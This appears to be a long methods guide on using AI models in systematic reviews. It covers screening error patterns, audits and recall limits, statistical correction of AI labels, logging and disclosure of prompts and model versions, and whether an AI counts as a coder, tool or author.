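Most reviews had one or two main causes of error. In a review of time pressure in software work, 15 of the models' 17 wrong inclusions were papers on a neighbouring topic. One model also excluded papers because it didn't classify security audits or interface design as software development, and a single line in the prompt could fix that. When an abstract leaves out a detail, the prompt can't supply it and can only tell the AI to keep the record when in doubt.

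A pattern of errors can also come from one model. In a review of studies done in the software industry, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly any claim of industrial relevance. Including every paper that either of two models accepted would have kept 228 of 445, while the human judge kept 33. Mäntylä and colleagues added a third model and required all three to agree, which cut the number to 43. They disclose that they changed the rule partly because of this result. A team that did the same would need to test the new rule on fresh records.

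When the AI's errors have no common cause, there is nothing to fix in the prompt, so it makes sense to return the task to people, who can code the affected fields themselves or verify every AI answer. If two people also disagree on the same records, the codebook needs work before anyone revises the prompt.

If reviewers keep testing the AI on new records until it passes, it can pass by luck. The protocol *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response* has two people code batches of 300 abstracts and revises the prompt until the AI agrees with them on at least 98%. If the AI's true agreement rate is 97% and the revisions don't change that, it has about a two in three chance of passing at least once in five batches. Percentage agreement is also a weak test when relevant abstracts are rare.

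To allow for repeated testing, the protocol can set a maximum number of tests and divide the permitted 5% risk of a false pass among them. With three tests, each has a limit of about 1.7%, so to support a claim of 90% recall, the AI would need a perfect score on 39 relevant records in a single test instead of 29. If it fails the last test, the task goes back to people. DEET, an open-source toolkit that Metzendorf and Callaghan (2026) presented in March, organises prompt development in this sequence of batches with a separate final evaluation.

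### Sensitivity analysis

Some AI errors will remain, and readers need to know whether those errors could change the review's answer. A sensitivity analysis repeats the main analysis under different assumptions. Suppose a meta-analysis pools 12 trials, and people extracted the results of eight while an AI alone extracted the other four.

| Trials in the analysis | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
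| All 12 | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.94 |
| The 8 that people extracted | 0.85 | 0.70 to 1.04 |
| The 4 that the AI extracted | 0.71 | 0.54 to 0.94 |

Without the AI's four trials, the benefit is no longer statistically significant, so the conclusion depends on trials that nobody has checked. This doesn't mean the AI made mistakes, because fewer trials give a wider interval, and the two groups' results are compatible with each other.

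The team can also recode the doubtful trials to see how much error the result could withstand. Suppose the four have equal weight and the same result. If the AI swapped the treatment and control groups in one of them, the correct pooled ratio would be 0.85, with an interval that ends just below 1. If it swapped them in two, the ratio would be 0.90, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.06. Two swaps would overturn the finding, so a person should extract the results of all four trials again, which is quick for so few.

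Studies that the AI wrongly excluded are harder to test because the team has no data for them. *Artificial intelligence in systematic reviews* describes how researchers compared the decisions of the AI in EasySLR, a commercial tool, with those of people in three completed reviews, then examined how leaving out each eligible study would have affected the review's results. A team can similarly run its analysis with and without the studies that its audit recovered. If those studies report weaker effects than the rest, wrongly excluded studies that the audit didn't reach may too, and people should read more of the exclusions.

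### Correcting a total from the audit

A team can also use a random audit to correct a total for the AI's average error. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 studies by funding source and marks 300 (30%) as industry-funded. People code a random 200 of the 1,000 without seeing the AI's labels.

| | People: industry | People: not industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: industry | 46 | 16 | 62 |
| AI: not industry | 4 | 134 | 138 |
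| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

In the audit, the AI's share is 31% and the people's is 25%, so the AI overstates the share by about 6 points:

corrected share = 30% + (25% − 31%) = 24%

The uncertainty comes from the 20 disagreements. D is the share of audited studies on which the codes differ (0.10), d is the average correction (−0.06) and n is the number audited:

margin = 1.96 × √((D − d²) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.0964 / 200) = 4.3 points

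The estimate is 24%, plus or minus about 4 points. The 200 human codes alone would give 25%, plus or minus 6, and people would have to code about 390 studies to match the narrower margin without the AI. The AI's labels help because the team knows the AI's share for all 1,000 studies exactly, so the audit only has to estimate the difference between the AI and the people. Both margins are a little too wide because they don't allow for the audit covering a fifth of the list. Corrected for that, they are 3.8 points with the AI and 5.4 without it.

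This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals are valid however inaccurate the algorithm is, but an inaccurate algorithm makes them wide. With these numbers, if the AI and the human coders disagreed on more than 38 of the 200 studies, using the AI's labels would make the estimate less precise than using the human codes alone.

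Design-based supervised learning, from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), avoids most of that loss by first using the audit to estimate how well the AI's label predicts the human code. Here people confirmed 74% of the AI's "industry" labels and found industry funding in 3% of the other studies they checked. Applying those rates to all 1,000 studies gives 0.30 × 74% + 0.70 × 3%, or about 24%, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. If the AI's labels were useless, the two rates would be about equal, and the result would be close to the estimate from the human codes alone. In the paper's tests on 18 text classification tasks, the method's estimates had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

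The method can also correct an analysis of individual studies, such as whether industry funding has become more common over time. In the simple version, each unaudited study keeps the AI's label, 1 or 0. Each audited study represents five, so it gets:

AI label + 5 × (human label − AI label)

The 16 studies that the AI wrongly marked as industry-funded get a value of −4, and the 4 industry-funded studies it missed get 5. These values mean nothing for a single study, but the values for all the studies add up to 240, the corrected total. The team can use them as the outcome in a linear regression.

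A pooled result can be corrected the same way. Suppose an AI extracts effect sizes from 400 studies and the weighted average is 0.35. People also extract effect sizes from a random 100 of those studies, and their values average 0.04 lower, using the same weights. The corrected average is 0.31. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the weights are about equal, the correction is uncertain by about 0.04 either way, on top of the usual uncertainty in a meta-analysis.

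### Assumptions, and where the correction fails

The correction depends on four conditions:

- The team drew the audit at random, and every study had a known chance of selection. People can't choose the studies that look doubtful and then use the formula above.
- The human codes are right. If people overlook a tenth of the industry-funded studies, the corrected 24% should be about 27%.
- One frozen prompt and model version labelled all 1,000 studies, and nobody revised the prompt on the 200 in the audit. Otherwise the AI makes fewer errors in the audit than elsewhere and the correction is too small.
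- The audit contains enough disagreements to estimate their spread. If it contains none, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is plainly wrong. The team should then use the limits for an audit that finds no errors.

The correction fixes the total but doesn't change the individual labels. Of the 238 unaudited studies that the AI marked as industry-funded, about 61 are probably mislabeled, and the team doesn't know which. It therefore can't publish a reliable list of industry-funded studies or accurately exclude them from a meta-analysis.

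The 2023 design-based method covers AI labels used as the outcome, so it doesn't cover the common question of whether industry-funded trials report larger effects, where the AI's label is the explanatory variable. The method also assumes that every document is available from the start, so a review that keeps adding studies needs a new audit as they arrive.

The correction is least suited to small meta-analyses, which are the most common kind in medicine. If people audit 5 of 20 trials, a single swapped pair of groups among the other 15 could reverse the result without the audit detecting it, so people should verify all 20. In screening, an audit can estimate how many relevant studies the AI missed but can't supply their results. DESTinY's list of unsolved problems includes how errors combine when a team automates several stages, and how to account for them in the uncertainty of the final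 result.

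## Recording and disclosing prompts, model versions and runs

An audit of an AI coder applies to the rest of its decisions only if the same prompt and model version produced them all. To show this, a team needs a log with a row for every decision the AI made. With a log, the team can also find every record that a faulty prompt affected, and outsiders can check decisions after the provider has withdrawn the model.

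### What to log for each decision

The model, prompt and settings can stay the same across thousands of decisions, so a team can record them once for each run (one pass of the AI over a set of records), number the run, and put that number beside every decision. The invented entry below covers one abstract in a review of exercise programmes for preventing falls in older people.

| What to log | Sample entry | Why |
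|---|---|---|
| Provider, exact model identifier and route | Example AI, example-4-2026-09-15, programming interface | Different versions code differently |
| Date and time | 12 October 2026, 14:07 | Links the decision to any later news of a change or fault |
| Prompt and its history | Version 7, full text on file. Changed on 9 October to count tai chi as exercise | Shows which rules applied to this record |
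| Settings | High reasoning effort, web search off, one record per request | Settings can change answers |
| Run | Run 3, main screening | Separates this answer from tests and repeats |
| Input text | Record 2117, title and abstract as exported on 1 October | Shows what the model had to work with |
| Raw output | "Include. The abstract does not exclude older adults." | Lets others check the step from answer to decision |
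| Parsing rule | The first word is the decision. Any other answer counts as "include" | Turns text into data the same way every time |
| Human decisions | Exclude (KM, 20 October; RO, 21 October), neither having seen the AI's answer | Shows who overrode the AI, and whether they worked blind |
| Final decision | Exclude, because all participants were aged 20 to 40 | Explains the override |

The parsing rule is easy to forget because it is usually a line of code. Software that searched the sample answer for the word "exclude" would have marked the record as excluded, although the model had kept it.

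The team should add the human decision beside the AI's answer instead of overwriting it, because calculating recall requires a record of the AI's errors.

The prompt's history needs to include the date and reason for each change, and the records the team used to test the prompt. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the audit used fresh records. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (June 2026), examined 229 studies covering 440 tests of language models on review tasks. For 99.8% of the tests, the original researchers did not report locking the test set before refining the prompt.

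### Why a product name is not enough

OpenAI can change the model behind the name "ChatGPT", and the product may add its own instructions, search the web or draw on earlier conversations. Web access is a particular problem when a team tests an AI on a published review, because the model could look up the list of included studies.

Two models used under the ChatGPT name can make opposite kinds of error. Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, gave ten models the same reviews and asked which items of a reporting checklist each review had met. GPT-4o correctly identified 97.3% of the items the reviews had met but only 33.9% of the unmet items. GPT-5 correctly identified 77.2% of the met items and 85.7% of the unmet ones. At those rates, a review that meets 33 of the 53 items would score about 45 with GPT-4o and 28 with GPT-5.

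Those figures come from ten reviews, though GPT-4o performed almost the same on ten from another field. The task was not screening, and a minor update to one model may change much less than a move from GPT-4o to GPT-5. A newer model isn't necessarily a better coder. In Huotala and colleagues' screening tests, the newer models missed more relevant records than the older ones.

Accuracy can depend heavily on the prompt. In Kataoka and colleagues' study, ten models averaged 45% accuracy without the checklist in the prompt and about 79% with it. A methods section that said only "we asked a language model to assess reporting" would not distinguish between these prompts. The order of the prompt's parts made little difference, with Claude Opus 4.1 scoring 80.4% when the checklist came before the article and 79.6% when it came after. GPT-5 failed to return complete answers at two of its three reasoning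 settings.

Providers that sell access to models through an API commonly offer a general model name and a dated identifier. They can point the general name to a newer version at any time, but the dated identifier refers to the same version until they retire it. A team should use the dated identifier. Once the provider retires that version, nobody outside the company can run it again.

Commercial review platforms make recording and disclosure harder because reviewers may see neither the prompt nor the model's name. Many teams use such platforms. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini, 2026) found 111 health reviews that reported using AI, the latest from September 2025. The most common tools were ASReview (24 reviews) and Rayyan's ranking feature (18). Eight reviews used OpenAI's models directly. Another 16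 tools were the reviewers' own, and many of those are probably unavailable to anyone else.

A team on such a platform can still log the feature it used, the date, the criteria it entered and every decision it exported. It can also check for unannounced changes by running the same 200 records at the start and end of the work. If two runs on one day differ on about 17 records and a run a month later differs from the first on 40, something on the platform has probably changed, and the earlier audit may not apply to the later decisions.

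### Run-to-run variation

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The two GPT-5.4 runs in Figalová and colleagues' screening study agreed on 91.7% of records, but most of those were exclusions. Of the 548 records that at least one run kept, both kept only about 454, so roughly one in six depended on which run the team used.

Variation also makes it hard to tell whether a setting matters. Kataoka and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 with four increasing limits on how much text it could use for reasoning. Its accuracy was 79.0%, 82.9%, 76.1% and 80.5%, and they chose the second setting. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily, and the test covered only five reviews, so the differences look more like chance than an effect of the limit. Repeating each setting a few times would have shown which it was.

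The ten same-day repeats in Cochrane's CESAR study will measure random variation but not the effect of a provider's changes over months. In *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, Jay (2026) plans to compare repeated runs of one model, runs of different models, and models with people at several review stages. Jay expects to report in mid-2027.

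### What repeated runs and downloadable models fix

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces random error. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a record 90% of the time and the runs are independent. A majority vote over three runs then gives that answer 97% of the time, which helps if the answer is right. But if the model usually excludes an eligible study, the vote cuts the study's chance of being included from 10% to about 3%. Keeping any record that at least one of the three runs includes would raise that chance to 27%, though reviewers would have more records to read.

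The GPT-5.4 runs followed the same pattern. The second run added about 16 eligible records, but both runs missed the same 40. A second run is therefore worth the small amount of extra screening, as long as the team doesn't treat agreement between runs as evidence that the answer is right.

A team that uses a downloadable model can keep the model's files and publish a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), so anyone with suitable hardware can run the same model years later, even if the provider stops offering it. The articles also never have to leave the team's own computers. Outputs may still differ slightly between machines or software versions, and people often run compressed copies that behave differently from the original, so the log should name the exact file and software.

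Using a downloadable model doesn't have to reduce accuracy. On the second set of ten reviews in Kataoka and colleagues' study, the downloadable GPT-OSS-120B was 80.9% accurate and GPT-5.1 was 80.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. The downloadable model cost $0.002 per review and GPT-5.1 cost $0.159. These results come from a single task. A fixed model also repeats its misreadings, so it needs the same audit as any other model.

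### What authors must publish

In the joint position statement, Flemyng and her co-authors list what review authors should report:

- the name, version and date of use of each AI tool;
- its purpose, the stages of the review it affected, and how the team used or modified it;
- the justification for using it, including evidence that it is sound and how the team validated it for this review;
- any financial or other interest the authors have in the tool, and who funds it;
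- its limitations, possible biases and the likely effect of each.

Under the third item, authors should also publish prompts, outputs, datasets and code "wherever possible and practical", and describe how they verified the outputs. A team can therefore comply without publishing its prompts if it has a good reason.

The statement includes a template for the protocol, with blanks for the tool, version, date, developer, purpose, customisation, justification and limitations. Flemyng's June 2026 article gives Cochrane's fuller version, in which authors also state the degree of human oversight, such as the steps they take to review, verify or override the AI's output. Under the older template, a team could describe a well-tested tool without explaining what people did with its answers.

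Most journals also expect authors to follow PRISMA 2020, a 27-item checklist for reporting systematic reviews. It requires "details of automation tools" in the descriptions of how authors selected studies, collected data and assessed risk of bias. Its flow diagram, which tracks records from the search to the final list, has separate counts for records excluded by people and by automation tools. PRISMA 2020 predates the use of chatbots in reviews and leaves authors to decide how much detail to report.

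### PRISMA-trAIce and the letter against it

*Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst, December 2025) proposed a more specific checklist called PRISMA-trAIce. Its developers collected items from existing guidelines on reporting AI research, kept those relevant to AI as a review tool, and fitted them to the structure of PRISMA 2020. The article gives the number of items as 14, but its table lists 17.

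| Detail | Position statement | PRISMA 2020 | PRISMA-trAIce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name and version | Yes | Only as "details" | Yes |
| Date of use | Yes | No | No |
| Full prompt | Where possible and practical | No | Yes, or a description and where to find it |
| Settings | As part of how the team used the tool | No | Yes |
| AI's outputs | Publish where possible and practical | No | Describe the format and any processing |
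| Human checking | Steps taken to verify | Number of people per record, and whether they worked independently | Also the share of outputs checked and the checkers' training |
| Separate counts of AI and human exclusions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Authors' interest in the tool | Yes | Competing interests in general | No |
| Run-to-run variation | No | No | No |

PRISMA-trAIce is the most useful of the three on prompts and human checking. It covers how authors refined the prompt, how they presented the AI's outputs to reviewers, and how they resolved disagreements. None of the three covers how many times the team ran the model or how much the answers changed between runs.

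In *PRISMA-trAIce*, a letter of 18 August 2026, Moher, Page and colleagues (2026) wrote as members of the PRISMA Executive, which approves official extensions, that they do not endorse the checklist. Their main reason is that its developers did not follow the approval process, which requires an application and consensus methods. They also argue that the PRISMA name signals rigorous development, that the article presenting the checklist contains very little information on how the items were chosen, and that authors may not know how to combine the checklist with PRISMA 2020.

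Holst had already acknowledged in the article that the checklist did not go through a Delphi study, in which experts vote on items over several rounds, and that nobody had tested it with users. Holst justified this on the grounds that a consensus process lasting years could produce a guideline that was obsolete on publication. The developers instead planned yearly revisions, with the checklist kept on GitHub and discussion on Discord, a chat platform.

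Moher and colleagues agree that PRISMA 2020 needs guidance on AI tools and wrote that their own would be available "soon", but it had not appeared by early December 2026. In April, PRISMA's list of extensions under development included PRISMA-AI, which is for reviews of AI interventions, such as a diagnostic program, and not for reviews that use AI as a tool.

The letter disputes the name and the process but doesn't criticise any individual item. Until the official guidance arrives, it seems reasonable to use the PRISMA-trAIce items as a working list, while stating that the review follows PRISMA 2020 and not describing the list as an official extension. By late November 2026, the journal's page for *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* listed about 40 citing articles, including the letter but no reply from the checklist's developers.

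*ELEVATE GenAI Reporting Guidelines for the Use of Large Language Models*, by Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues, presents a checklist for health economics. They tried it on two published studies, one of them about literature reviews, and acknowledge that it needs more testing.

### How often reviews disclose AI use

Nobody has a good estimate of how many reviews that use AI disclose it, because undisclosed use can't be counted. Abogunrin and colleagues found 111 reviews, of which 38 were from the first nine months of 2025. That is very few, since researchers were already publishing tens of thousands of systematic reviews a year a decade earlier. The search would have missed reviews that mention AI only deep in the methods section, so the true number is higher. Jay acknowledges that some of the supposedly AI-free reviews in the planned comparison may have used AI without reporting it.

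Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure*, studied 188 reviews, found in a May 2025 search, that had a dedicated statement on AI use. Two reported their prompts, and two others described in general terms what the model did.

This 1% is less alarming than it looks because 173 of the reviews used AI only for writing tasks such as proofreading, where the prompt hardly matters. The other 15 are more worrying because at most one of them shared prompts or descriptions. Three of the four reviews that did so were in the writing-only group.

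Authors report human work poorly too. Of the same 188 reviews, 61% did not state whether two people had independently screened the full texts, and 53% did not state whether two had extracted the data. Reporting is only somewhat better in studies that test language models on review tasks. Lai and colleagues scored these studies from 0 to 1 for completeness, and the averages were 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for the protocol. Citing a published evaluation is therefore a weaker way to justify using an AI tool, since readers often can't tell whether the evaluation covered the same model.

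### Objections to publishing everything

The most common complaint about logs is their length. A log with 5,000 decisions would fill hundreds of pages, but nobody needs to print it. At about 2 kilobytes per abstract, the input text for 5,000 records takes 10 megabytes, and the decisions take less. The position statement allows authors to put long details in a table or supplement. The main burden is setting up the log, which takes little time if software writes each row as the AI runs, but reconstructing a log afterwards may be impossible.

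Copyright often prevents a team from republishing what it sent to the model, because publishers own many abstracts and most full texts. Kataoka and colleagues started with 257 published reviews and could release only the 108 with Creative Commons licences. A team can instead publish each article's identifier, the software that turned the PDF into text, and a checksum of the resulting text. Anyone with legal access to the articles can then rebuild the input and confirm that it matches the checksum. Copyright can also restrict the publication of raw outputs that quote long passages.

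Uploading the articles raises a separate legal question, which PRISMA-trAIce covers in its item on data handling. For unpublished manuscripts, Kataoka and colleagues consider AI use acceptable if everyone involved discloses it, the service encrypts the files and restricts access, and the provider doesn't train its models on them. These conditions are also a sensible minimum for a review team's articles, but they don't replace checking the publisher's licence.

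Companies that sell review software may regard their prompts as trade secrets. The position statement acknowledges that commercial developers are often opaque about their tools' limitations, and it calls on them to publish how the tools work and how well they perform. Flemyng reports that some developers made information public after Cochrane contacted them, because many hadn't known what reviewers need. A company can disclose its model version and the dates of any changes without revealing its prompt. If it refuses even that, the team has a good reason to choose another tool, and Flemyng includes an unresponsive or opaque developer among her grounds for stopping.

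Validation within the review partly makes up for a secret prompt, because reviewers can check the decisions without knowing the prompt. That validation doesn't help the next team, which can't know whether the platform still uses the same prompt.

A disclosure can also meet a formal requirement without giving readers anything to check. The 188 statements that Bastounis and colleagues collected describe checking AI output in nearly the same wording, which suggests that many authors used a publisher's standard sentence. Such a sentence shows only that the authors accept responsibility.

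A more specific statement can have the same weakness. The 2026 review *Timing of aneurysm repair and clinical outcomes after aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage* discloses that a language model helped to exclude clearly out-of-scope records at the title stage, and that two reviewers verified every record it flagged. The statement names no model, version or prompt. Because people checked every exclusion, the missing model name matters less than if the AI had decided alone. A more important omission is how many records the model flagged and how many of those the reviewers put back. Those numbers would let readers judge how much the review relied on the AI and whether the checking ever changed anything.

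If a team can publish only one part of its log, the best choice is the list of decisions, showing the AI's answer and the human codes for each record. Readers can check these against the abstracts even after the model is retired, when the prompt would show only what the team intended.

### What belongs in the protocol, the paper and the supplement

In the reviews that Bastounis and colleagues studied, the median time from registering a protocol to submitting the paper was 267 days. A provider could easily replace a model in that time. The protocol should therefore name the planned version and state what the team will do if that version becomes unavailable, such as rerun all records with the replacement and draw a new audit sample.

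| Place | What goes there |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Planned tool and version, its tasks, the pass mark, the size of the audit, how people will check, and the rule for a change of model |
| Paper | Exact version and dates, settings that differ from the default, who checked what, the audit result, changes from the protocol, interests, limitations and a link to the full record |
| Supplement or repository | All prompt versions, the log, raw outputs, parsing code, audit codes, repeated runs, and identifiers and checksums for texts under copyright |

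The University of Göttingen's *AI disclosure in systematic reviews and meta analyses* also advises authors to state the limits they set on the AI, such as barring it from final inclusion decisions, and to tell readers where to find the full record.

A methods paragraph for the invented falls review could read:

> The review team used Example 4 (identifier example-4-2026-09-15, Example AI) to screen titles and abstracts on 12 October 2026, through the company's API, with high reasoning effort and web search off. KM wrote the prompt and revised it six times on 300 randomly chosen records, which KM and RO had screened by hand. The model then screened the other 5,000 records, one per request. It excluded 4,600, kept 388 and gave 12 unusable answers, which the team counted as inclusions. KM and RO independently screened these 400 records and included 95 studies after reading the full texts. They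 also coded a random 920 of the exclusions, mixed with 80 of the 400 kept records, without seeing the model's answers. None of the 920 was eligible, so recall was at least 88% (one-sided 95% confidence limit), above the 85% the protocol required. A repeat run on 200 records changed 11 answers. The model may perform worse on abstracts that are not in English, which made up 4% of the records. No author has an interest in Example AI. Supplement 1 contains all prompt versions, and Supplement 2 lists every decision.

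A team using a commercial platform would replace the identifier with the platform's name, release number and dates of use, and state that the company did not disclose its model or prompt.

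## Should the AI count as a coder, a tool or a co-author?

The sample methods paragraph for the falls review describes the model much as it describes KM and RO, the two people who screened alongside it. The team could instead have cited the model as a tool, like a statistics package, or listed it as a co-author, and each of these three roles would require different work from the team.

| Status | What the team must do | Where the paper covers it | Who answers for errors |
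|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Choose software that somebody has validated for the task, and cite it with its version | Methods or reference list | The human authors |
| Coder | Train it on the codebook, test its agreement with people on this review's records, and settle disagreements | Methods and results | The human authors |
| Author | Have it approve the final text and answer questions about the work | Byline | The AI, together with the other authors |

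Software that removes duplicate records is a tool in this sense, but a language model that screens records or extracts data is not, because reviewers must check every answer or test the model on their own records, much as they would with a new research assistant.

### The ICMJE and COPE rules

Many medical journals follow the authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

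1. They made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the text or reviewed it critically.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Coding is a way of acquiring data, so a model that codes 5,000 records arguably does the work in ICMJE's first authorship criterion, and one that drafts the discussion does the work in the second. The fourth criterion rules out both as authors because, according to ICMJE, a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

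The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position in February 2023. COPE (2023) adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. For example, if a team compares diagnostic programs and screens the studies with a model from one of the manufacturers, the human authors have to tell readers about the conflict because the model can't.

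ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January, in a new section on publishing. AI still cannot be an author. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, failing to disclose AI use may require correction and can count as misconduct in some circumstances. Authors report AI used for data collection or analysis in the methods, and AI used for writing help in the acknowledgements. A team that uses one model to extract data and polish the prose therefore has to disclose it in both places.

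Publishers have similar rules. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* bars AI from authorship and lets the publisher ask for prompts and outputs, which is another reason to keep a log.

### The case for "coder"

Research assistants often code studies without becoming authors, and ICMJE gives "collected data" as an example of a contribution to acknowledge. A team can therefore call the AI a coder without taking a view on whether an AI can be an author.

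The comparison with assistants isn't exact, though. ICMJE also asks that everyone who meets the first criterion be allowed to review the draft and approve the final version, and it warns against using the later criteria to exclude colleagues. An assistant who extracted half the data may therefore have a claim to authorship even if the team never sent them the draft, whereas the AI has no such claim. A team that cites its treatment of assistants as a precedent should check that it treated them properly.

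Calling the AI a coder also commits the team to tests that reviewers already know how to run, such as piloting the codebook, coding blind and measuring agreement. Calling it a tool suggests a citation and a version number. But reviewers developed the coder tests for pairs of people, and agreement can't reveal studies that both coders missed, so an AI coder also needs an audit and a recall figure. Human coders arguably need them too, but teams rarely audit people.

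The label also leaves responsibility with people. ICMJE expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part of the work, so if KM wrote the prompt and ran the model, KM is responsible for the model's 5,000 decisions. COPE makes authors fully responsible even for the parts that an AI tool produced, so they cannot use "the AI coder did it" as an excuse.

KM has more responsibility than the supervisor of a human assistant. An assistant can raise a doubt or refuse to guess, and may lose the job for inventing data. The model faces no such consequences, so KM bears the blame alone.

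### Objections to "coder"

An AI coder can repeat one mistake across thousands of records. Suppose four assistants split 5,000 abstracts, and one reads "older people" as over 75 when the protocol means over 65. That misreading affects about 1,250 records, but a model that makes it affects all 5,000. Running the model again may not help. Yamoah and colleagues ran theirs at three temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and got the same answer every time on all 8,277 records, so each run missed the same three relevant studies. They also report using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word whatever the temperature, so the identical answers are less surprising than they look.

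Consistency also helps, because a mistake that affects many records will show up in a modest audit, and the team can correct the prompt and rerun everything quickly. The assistant's misreading affects only a quarter of the records, but correcting it means rereading 1,250 abstracts, which takes about 19 hours. However, an audit will probably miss a misreading that makes the review lose only two or three studies.

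Models may also share errors, as they did in the screening tests. People do too, so this alone doesn't disqualify the AI as a coder, but it is a good reason to count all the models and runs in a review as one coder. Yamoah and colleagues calculated some of their agreement figures by counting one person and three runs of the same model as four raters. The person and the model agreed on 86.4% of records. Averaged over the six possible pairs of raters, agreement would be 93.2%, because three of those pairs compare the model with itself.

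Another objection is that reviewers can't question an AI about its reasons as they could a colleague. Suppose KM excluded a trial because all the participants lived in nursing homes, and RO points out that the protocol doesn't mention nursing homes. The two can then agree on a rule. A model will also give a reason if asked, but it generates that reason as new text, which may not describe what produced the original answer.

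People's explanations of their coding decisions aren't fully reliable either, especially after they have coded several hundred more abstracts. To settle a disagreement, the team mainly needs the passage each coder relied on and the rule they applied. The team can have the model record both with every answer. But the model can't change its mind for good reasons in a discussion, so a person should settle disagreements, preferably without knowing which answer came from the AI.

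The AI also didn't learn the codebook by discussing it. Human assistants improve the codebook by asking questions, such as whether tai chi counts as exercise. A model given an unclear rule will often pick one interpretation and continue. Training on examples can make up for some of this. Before Yamoah and colleagues trained their small model on human decisions, it kept nearly every record and agreed with the human coder on 6.5% of them. After about two minutes of training, it agreed on 86.4%. But the model only learned to reproduce decisions people had already made, and the training gave nobody a reason to reconsider the rules. Two people should still pilot the codebook together, even if the AI will do most of the coding.

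The most worrying objection to counting the AI as a coder is that it could mislead readers. A review screened by one person and one model could report that "two independent coders screened every record". That would be true in a sense, but most readers would assume that two people with knowledge of the subject had read each abstract. When Flemyng and her co-authors suggest adding AI as a second "reviewer" in rapid reviews, they put the word in quotation marks.

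A review can make the AI's role clear with a plain sentence such as "One person and one AI coder independently screened each record". This sentence belongs in the methods, and also in the abstract if the abstract describes the screening. "Double coding" and "in duplicate" should refer only to people. A team that is reluctant to disclose this arrangement probably shouldn't use it.

Calling the model a tool wouldn't solve any of these problems, and it would make the team less likely to test for them.

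### When the model drafts the codebook or writes the synthesis

Some teams may ask a model to go well beyond coding and draft the eligibility criteria, choose the categories for sorting studies or write the synthesis. Those tasks are close to the ones ICMJE lists for authors, and leaving a junior researcher who had done them off the byline would be ghost authorship. By that reasoning, a team that signs a synthesis written by a model is taking credit for work it didn't do.

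Levy (2024) goes further in *AI Authorship*, arguing that authorship doesn't require responsibility. Existing practice offers some support. The authorship policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, lets people who die before publication remain co-authors with their family's or estate's permission, although they can't answer questions about the paper. But a model never accepts responsibility, whereas an author who died had the chance to do so while alive, and the surviving authors can answer for the work.

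As a compromise, a reader of that post proposes listing the AI as a co-author without giving it any responsibility. The ACM already makes every author responsible for the whole paper, so the human authors would have to answer for the model's part anyway. Another reader replies that credit should go to whoever takes the blame, and that holding software accountable is pointless because it makes no difference to the software.

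The compromise is workable, but it would do little for readers, because a name on the byline doesn't show what the model did. One sentence in the methods can do that: "Example 4 proposed 14 categories, of which KM and RO merged three and redefined five." The compromise would also make bibliographic databases less useful. ICMJE notes that MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, lists every name on the byline as an author, so a widely used model would soon be credited with thousands of unrelated papers. Disclosure also solves much of the problem with ghost authorship, which is that readers don't know who did the work.

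Some people would want more than disclosure. Purvis's authorship statement on generative AI advises authors not to let AI generate a core contribution, and a review's categories could well be one. ICMJE's rules are looser and mainly require people to disclose AI use, check the output and take responsibility for it.

Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, offers a test between these positions. Bjerre defines an author as the person who can answer for the text, and argues that AI does harm when it erodes people's ability to understand, evaluate and redirect the work. By that test, a team can use categories a model proposed if KM can explain why the review sorts programmes by intensity and not by setting. The team isn't ready to publish if KM's only explanation is that the model suggested it.

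Letting one model do several of these jobs also weakens the checks. If it invents the categories and then codes the studies, close agreement with people who use its definitions shows that the definitions are clear, but not that the categories suit the review's question. People therefore need to judge the categories against the protocol before measuring agreement. They also need to compare the model's synthesis with the data table, not only with the model's own summaries of the studies.

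### The dispute in mathematics

Models now do some of the most original work in mathematics, and mathematicians argued about authorship throughout 2026. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share had been 4% in April. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) reserves credit and responsibility for humans. It argues that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it. The declaration has more than 4,400 signatories and the support of the International Mathematical Union.

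OpenAI argues, in a statement quoted by Silicon Reckoner, that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result came about. The company takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness. Its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as author, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026).

Anthropic credited its model, Claude, when the model improved a long-standing result on the Riemann zeta function. The company published the write-up as "Claude's paper", and two of its mathematicians checked it.

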